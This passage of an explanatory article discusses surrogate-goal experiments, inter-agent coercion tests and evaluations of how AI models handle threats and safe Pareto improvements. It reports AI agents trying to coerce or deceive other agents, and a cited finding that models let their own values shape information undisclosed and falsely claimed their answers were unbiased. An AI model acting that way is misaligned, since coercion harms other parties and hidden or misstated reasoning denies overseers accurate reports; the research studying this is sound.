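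The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with statements about goals and personality. None of the methods changed the answers much, but this is weak evidence because only 197 of about 2,200 statements got a valid answer from every combination of model and method. None of those 197 came from the group about wanting to acquire wealth, where a goal about burning money seems especially likely to change the answers.

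### What equal responses mean for leverage

The experiment shows that engineers can produce the equal responses that relocation depends on, at least in short written scenarios, and that the three-step method does this with few side effects.

The experiment measured only how often a model gave in to a fixed demand, whereas concession equivalence requires equal responses to both kinds of threat whatever the demand. The scenarios have adjustable sums and tones, and an option for the threatener to argue that the target should mind the burning money, but the published results don't use these variations. A model that responds equally to both kinds of threat when one sum is demanded may not do so for another, especially if it has been fine-tuned. The three-step method is safer in this respect, because a correct translation preserves whatever the threatener demands. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest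 that future experiments could directly measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

The experiment also had no real threatener. The researchers decided in advance which threat each model would face, so the results don't show whether anyone would choose to burn money instead of spreading rumours. The users had no chance to change their models' instructions once they knew the threats would be harmless.

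The models could only give in or refuse. Outside the experiment, David might respond to the threat of rumours by planning some good publicity, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. A harmful threat may also draw in a third party who wouldn't care about money being burned. Oesterheld and colleagues regard these as conceptual problems that more training data wouldn't solve, because designers would first have to decide what counts as an equivalent response.

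The three steps would also be harder to keep separate in an AI agent that works on its own for days. The agent might come across the original threat again in its emails or notes. If it knew that its developers used this method, it might also suspect that the threat it was reading was a translation, and refuse because it expected no real harm.

### Tests on newer models

The researchers fine-tuned their models in April 2024, and those models are now several generations old. Newer models should be better at detecting and translating threats, but they may also give in to threats less often.

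*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes tests in which one AI agent tries to get another's approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. Of the attempted-coercion transcripts, 54% contained a conditional threat, ranging from zero to nearly 100% depending on the attacking model. Agents that rejected a request despite a threat named the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their assessment 77% of the time. In 13% of its rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. Messages approving a request contained 71 sentences about the threats or their consequences, none of which gave the threats as a reason for approving.

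If these messages reflect how the agents decide, the agents resemble the earlier models that never gave in. Giving such an agent a surrogate goal would be easy, since it would only have to refuse harmless threats as it refuses harmful ones. The threatener would have no leverage with either kind of threat, and would have little reason to prefer the harmless one. If he made and carried out a harmful threat anyway, the surrogate goal would not have prevented the harm.

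However, the rejection figures don't show how often coercion succeeded, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. *Value Leakage*, a 2026 paper that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its publications, found that models' own values influence the information they give users, often without disclosure. On one estimation task, Claude models falsely claimed in their reasoning that their answers were unbiased. An agent could likewise give in to a threat and offer a different reason.

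The Center's own evaluations instead test whether models would mistakenly rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) discusses how to run such tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure. DiGiovanni's research agenda lists several candidate failures, such as recommending an irreversible commitment without looking for better options, rejecting an SPI because the model has misunderstood the other side's incentives, and being overconfident about questions on which experts still disagree.

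DiGiovanni plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. He focuses on clear mistakes because attempts to change a model's bargaining behaviour more broadly could have harmful side effects. He thinks such mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much he can infer from the results about future AIs.

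According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk has posted a brief report on its first evaluations, which test whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. It is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs, but has very few people to do the work. Its 2026 publications do not include a repeat of the surrogate-goal experiment on newer models.

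In April 2026, DiGiovanni wrote that the models he and his colleagues had tried were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given plenty of background material. He called this evidence anecdotal. If he is right, that favours the three-step method over the simple prompt, because the model that decides whether to give in doesn't need to understand surrogate goals.
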